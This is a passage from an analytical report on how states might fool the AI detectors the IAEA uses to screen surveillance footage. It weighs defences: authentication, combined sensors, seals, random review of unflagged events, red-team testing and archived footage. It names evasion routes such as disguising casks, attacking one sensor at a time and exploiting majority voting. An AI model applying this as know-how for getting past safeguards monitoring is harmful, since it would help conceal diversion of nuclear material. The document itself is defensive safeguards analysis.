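Noticing a missed target takes more work than rejecting a false alarm, because someone has to search the whole picture instead of just looking inside the box the model drew. People are less likely to do that search if the model is nearly always right, so a highly accurate detector could make its own rare misses harder to catch.

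Inspectors may do better than these participants, most of whom were recruited online. In a second task, nuclear fuel cycle experts looked for cooling towers with the help of a model that was right 80% of the time. When the model was wrong, the experts were no less accurate than they were without help, whereas novices did worse. But there were few experts, and people have more reason to stay alert when a model is right 80% of the time than when it is right 99% of the time.

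Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting models to produce more false alarms and fewer misses. An inspectorate could also mix the 69 random events with the 11 flagged ones and hide which are which, so that the reviewer has to search all 80. It could add a few recordings of cask movements staged by the reviewers' colleagues to measure how often reviewers recognise one.

### What authentication rules out

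A camera that authenticates its pictures computes a short code from each picture, the time and a secret key stored inside the camera. The inspectorate's software checks whether the code matches the picture, and it won't match if someone has changed even one pixel. Because the code also covers the time, nobody can send last week's uneventful footage in place of today's.

In some systems, the camera and the inspectorate hold the same key, so anyone who steals it from either can forge pictures. Other systems give the inspectorate a different key, which can check codes but not create them. In both cases, the camera needs an enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it, because a person who reaches the electronics might change the picture before the camera computes the code. The IAEA says its current cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection and several kinds of tamper indication.

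Authentication matters a great deal for learned detectors because it stops a state from editing image files unnoticed, and researchers edited image files in most of the experiments with very high success rates. But it works only if, before the model processes a picture, the software checks its authentication code and rejects it if the check fails.

Authentication forces the state to change what is physically in the hall instead of editing the recorded file. This usually makes a calculated attack less reliable, but the state can still stage a scene that passes authentication by ordinary disguise, such as covering a cask with a tarpaulin or placing a radioactive source in front of a monitor.

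Rocchi, an IAEA specialist, said in a talk that digital authentication isn't possible where high radiation requires analogue cameras, such as in shielded cells for handling spent fuel. Lack of space or the need to share a signal with the facility's own camera can also prevent it. In 2013 the agency began testing a chip that monitors wiring for changes, which could protect the signal in such places and avoid the expense of specially made conduits.

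### Combining sensors

A pattern printed to fool a camera won't fool a radiation monitor. Writing about military sensors in 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND noted that attacks on learned models usually worked on only one kind of sensor. They recommended combining several kinds, but warned that the sensors can fail together and that a simple majority vote among them may not be enough.

Their example was a fatal accident in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of earlier movement that it needed to predict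 a collision.

Zhang and colleagues inferred from the accident investigators' report that the software had relied on each sensor's detections as they arrived instead of combining them. The crash is therefore better evidence of the harm from combining sensors badly than of how often good combinations fail. It was also an accident, whereas a state would look for conditions in which the sensors fail together.

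The investigators reported that a later version of the software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping such a record in any system that combines sensors. In a storage hall, a system that had recorded a cask leaving the pond would still list a cask as due at the store, even if the next camera's detector classified it as something else.

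How much a second sensor helps depends on whether it misses the same events:

chance that both miss = a × b

Here a is the chance that the camera's detector misses a movement, and b is the chance that the radiation monitor misses it *if the detector has missed it*. Suppose each misses 20% of movements. If their errors are independent, b is also 20%, and together they miss only 4% of movements.

Now suppose that in one movement out of ten, some condition in the hall makes both sensors fail. In the other nine, each fails independently about 11% of the time, so each still misses 20% overall. But about 11% of movements now get past both sensors, nearly three times as many as before. A state that could create the condition whenever it wanted would escape both every time. Testing each sensor separately would show the same 20% miss rate with or without this shared weakness, so inspectors have to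 test them together.

A majority vote creates another weakness, because the state has to fool only two of three sensors instead of all three. If three independent sensors each miss 10% of movements, the majority misses 2.8%, while an alarm that sounds when any one sensor reacts misses only 0.1%. Voting does save inspectors' time by reducing false alarms. If each sensor gives a false alarm 1% of the time, the combined rate is about 3% when any one sensor can trigger the alarm and about 0.03% when a majority must agree.

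Two cameras may not be independent checks if their classifiers use the same public backbone. A camera and a radiation monitor have less in common, but a single model that combined their readings would add its own weakness. A second sensor also has to be bought, installed and maintained. The IAEA has only about 400 radiation and other sensors for its more than 1,400 cameras, so many cameras probably have no such sensor nearby.

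Most of the evidence for combining sensors is reasoning about how the sensors work. RAND attacked camera, radar and voice models separately but didn't try to fool a combined system. Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop also recommended combining data from several sources, but to gain deeper insight rather than specifically to resist deception.

### Checks on the material itself

A camera has to catch the removal of material, which may last an hour. Later checks, which don't depend on the fooled model, have much longer to find the loss because the material stays missing until someone returns or replaces it.

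Unannounced inspections are more likely to catch a long diversion than a short one. Suppose inspectors visit on four random days a year, and any visit while fuel is missing would reveal the absence. They would have a 51% chance of catching a 60-day absence, but only a 5% chance of catching a five-day one. Surprise visits are therefore a good complement to cameras against long diversions, but a poor substitute for them against brief ones.

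The evidence for unannounced inspections comes largely from the theory of inspection games. The IAEA's count of field verifications measures its effort but doesn't measure how often a surprise visit would find something that a planned visit would miss. In its January 2026 list of priorities, the agency is still seeking help with tools for planning random inspections and drawing random samples of items.

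Visits take staff time and interrupt the operator's work, and sometimes inspectors can't travel safely. Xinhua reported that the agency, at its November 2026 symposium, spoke of unprecedented risks to safeguards operations in the field since 2022. If these risks make visits less frequent, inspectors will rely more on remote cameras and the models that sort their footage.

Seals cost less than visits while they remain in place, though someone has to attach and verify them. If a detector misses a cask's removal from a store, a broken seal on the cask or the door may still reveal it. But a seal can protect only what is supposed to stay shut, so it doesn't help while the operator is loading the cask, which is when a learned detector may be monitoring most closely. The number of seals the agency checks shows how widely it uses them, but not how often a skilled opponent could defeat one. The January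 2026 list also includes better security for seals and similar devices.

The evidence from real cases is stronger for environmental sampling, since particles contradicted Iran's account of the Kalaye workshop and were found at the Syrian site after its destruction. Samples are most useful when a state has processed material in a place where it said it had not. They are less useful for checking whether an intact cask left a hall, because a hall that stores spent fuel may contain traces of it anyway. The IAEA hopes to get better at dating the uranium and plutonium in such samples, which could help show when processing took place.

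Laboratory capacity limits how many samples the agency can use this way. One of the 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support is keeping and expanding its capacity to analyse environmental samples, by replacing critical instruments and qualifying new laboratories.

Measuring declared material again should be the most direct check, but this is difficult for spent fuel. The IAEA is still looking for a way to measure material quantitatively in closed containers in spent-fuel ponds. Another of the 17 priorities is a more efficient way to find out whether part of the material in a spent-fuel assembly is missing. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for spent fuel in casks, which the agency's own detector was built to track.

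A rough calculation shows how much these checks matter. Suppose a person reviewing all 700 events would recognise a hidden cask movement 72% of the time, and visits, seals and measurements would independently reveal the loss half the time. The state's chance of being caught is then 86%. If the state fools the model and inspectors review a random tenth of the unflagged events, the chance falls to 54%. If the other checks would instead reveal the loss 95% of the time, fooling the model lowers the chance only from 99% to 95%, so the state gains very little.

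### Attacking the tools before a state does

An inspectorate can also look for a detector's weaknesses by assigning testers to fool it. Zhang and colleagues recommend reproducing published attacks in simulations or with real objects to see which matter in practice. Some published attacks failed when Zhang's team tried them, so testers can also keep an inspectorate from spending money on threats that don't work outside a laboratory.

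Farley and Katinas's work on pictures of uranium cylinders is a small example from safeguards, and their success is evidence that a team of this kind can find errors that routine testing doesn't. A test for inspectors would also require the real detector, a real hall and permission to stage cask movements, and the team would have to attack the random review and the second sensor as well as the model.

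If the team staged 30 disguised movements and the detector flagged every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that it was below 1%, the team would need 299 movements without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of disguise the team had tried, in roughly the same proportions.

A team that finds a weakness has therefore learned more than a team that finds none. One reproducible failure is enough to justify retraining the detector, moving a camera or adding a seal.

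Such tests require halls, staff and time from an agency with a strained budget. They also produce a list of the detector's weaknesses, which would be valuable to a state that obtained it. The agency would have to repeat the tests whenever someone retrained the model, since fixing one error can introduce others. The Joint Research Centre's trainer creates a separate model for each camera and area of interest, so an inspectorate couldn't test them all thoroughly. It would have to choose a random selection or concentrate on the most sensitive halls.

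The agency has let outsiders examine sensitive surveillance technology before. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, a 2014 presentation, notes that the purchase of the current cameras involved independent third-party assessments, though these covered the equipment and its suppliers, not models.

### Keeping footage for later models

A state that fools today's detector could still be caught when the inspectorate runs a later one on footage it has kept, because the state can't go back and improve the disguise.

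The experiments on transfer suggest that a newer model with a different design has a fair chance of catching what the old one missed, but an inspectorate can't count on it. In the tests by Musso and colleagues, attacks designed on one backbone seldom worked against a detector built on another, but the strongest attack that Wang and colleagues tested usually fooled a network of a different type. If each of five later models had an independent 30% chance of finding the event, at least one would find it 83% of the time. That figure would be lower for models with similar training.

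If inspectors found one disguised cask movement, they could use search tools to look through years of archived footage for others disguised the same way. Puyleart and colleagues built several forensic tools for surveillance footage along with the text search in their FatCat prototype.

Zhang and colleagues write that once defenders know about an attack, they may need days to weeks to develop a fix and weeks more to train staff in new procedures, though they can install a software update within hours. The time they take to notice the attack varies much more and depends on luck and how often they make spot checks. Random review can therefore also reveal an attack early enough to search the archive while there is still time to act on the findings.

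Storage needn't be expensive. If 1,400 cameras each took a picture every ten minutes, they would take about 74 million a year. At half a megabyte each, that is about 37 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The total would rise in proportion to the picture rate.

The larger task is reviewing what the new model flags. Even if it wrongly flagged only one picture in 10,000, re-examining one year of pictures would produce about 7,400 false alarms. The inspectorate would also have to protect confidential footage for longer and keep the means to check its authentication codes, since a state might otherwise claim that an old picture was forged.

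Later discovery may also come too late to stop a weapon, so it can't replace a check that works within weeks. It can still expose a state's false account, and it may deter a state that expects to remain under safeguards for decades.

### What the IAEA plans publicly

The agency's public plans include many of these elements but don't connect them to the deception of learned models. The report of the 2025 workshop calls for human oversight, quality control of AI outputs throughout a tool's life and attention to AI within wider security measures. It discusses deepfakes and warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could be vulnerable to unauthorised access and manipulated data. It doesn't discuss how someone could evade a detector by changing what is in the camera's view.

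This omission affects how well the recommended measures would work. Quality control limited to the events a model flags will reveal its false alarms but not its misses. Inspectors would have to review unflagged events as well to find the misses, and the report doesn't recommend this.

The IAEA's January 2026 priorities come closer, since they cover both evaluating the vulnerabilities of unattended systems and quickly detecting and dealing with breaches. Their example is checking the integrity of conduits, which concerns tampering with equipment rather than misleading a model. The wording could also cover detectors that process the footage, but someone would have to decide to include them.

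The 17 top priorities include tools for advanced analytics, such as AI, but not that item or another relevant one, the use of statistics to assess the agency's own detection probability. The ranking shows where the agency most needs outside support, so the agency may still consider vulnerabilities important. But the ranking suggests that outside help may arrive sooner for building models than for testing how they fail.

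IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026), published in February, listed the deployment of AI, information security, and the oversight and lifecycle management of AI tools as topics for the November symposium. It also listed governance of technologies that could undermine safeguards, with AI as an example. Papers on fooling a detector would have fitted under several of these headings, but no heading mentioned the subject explicitly.

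The next generation of cameras may have a more lasting effect. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* expected the IAEA to need replacements from 2025 onwards and to use them for at least ten years. The agency's top priorities include new capabilities for future cameras, such as surveillance that doesn't rely on visible light. A second kind of image could make a printed pattern or a painted disguise much harder to use, if the agency tests both kinds together against people trying to fool them.
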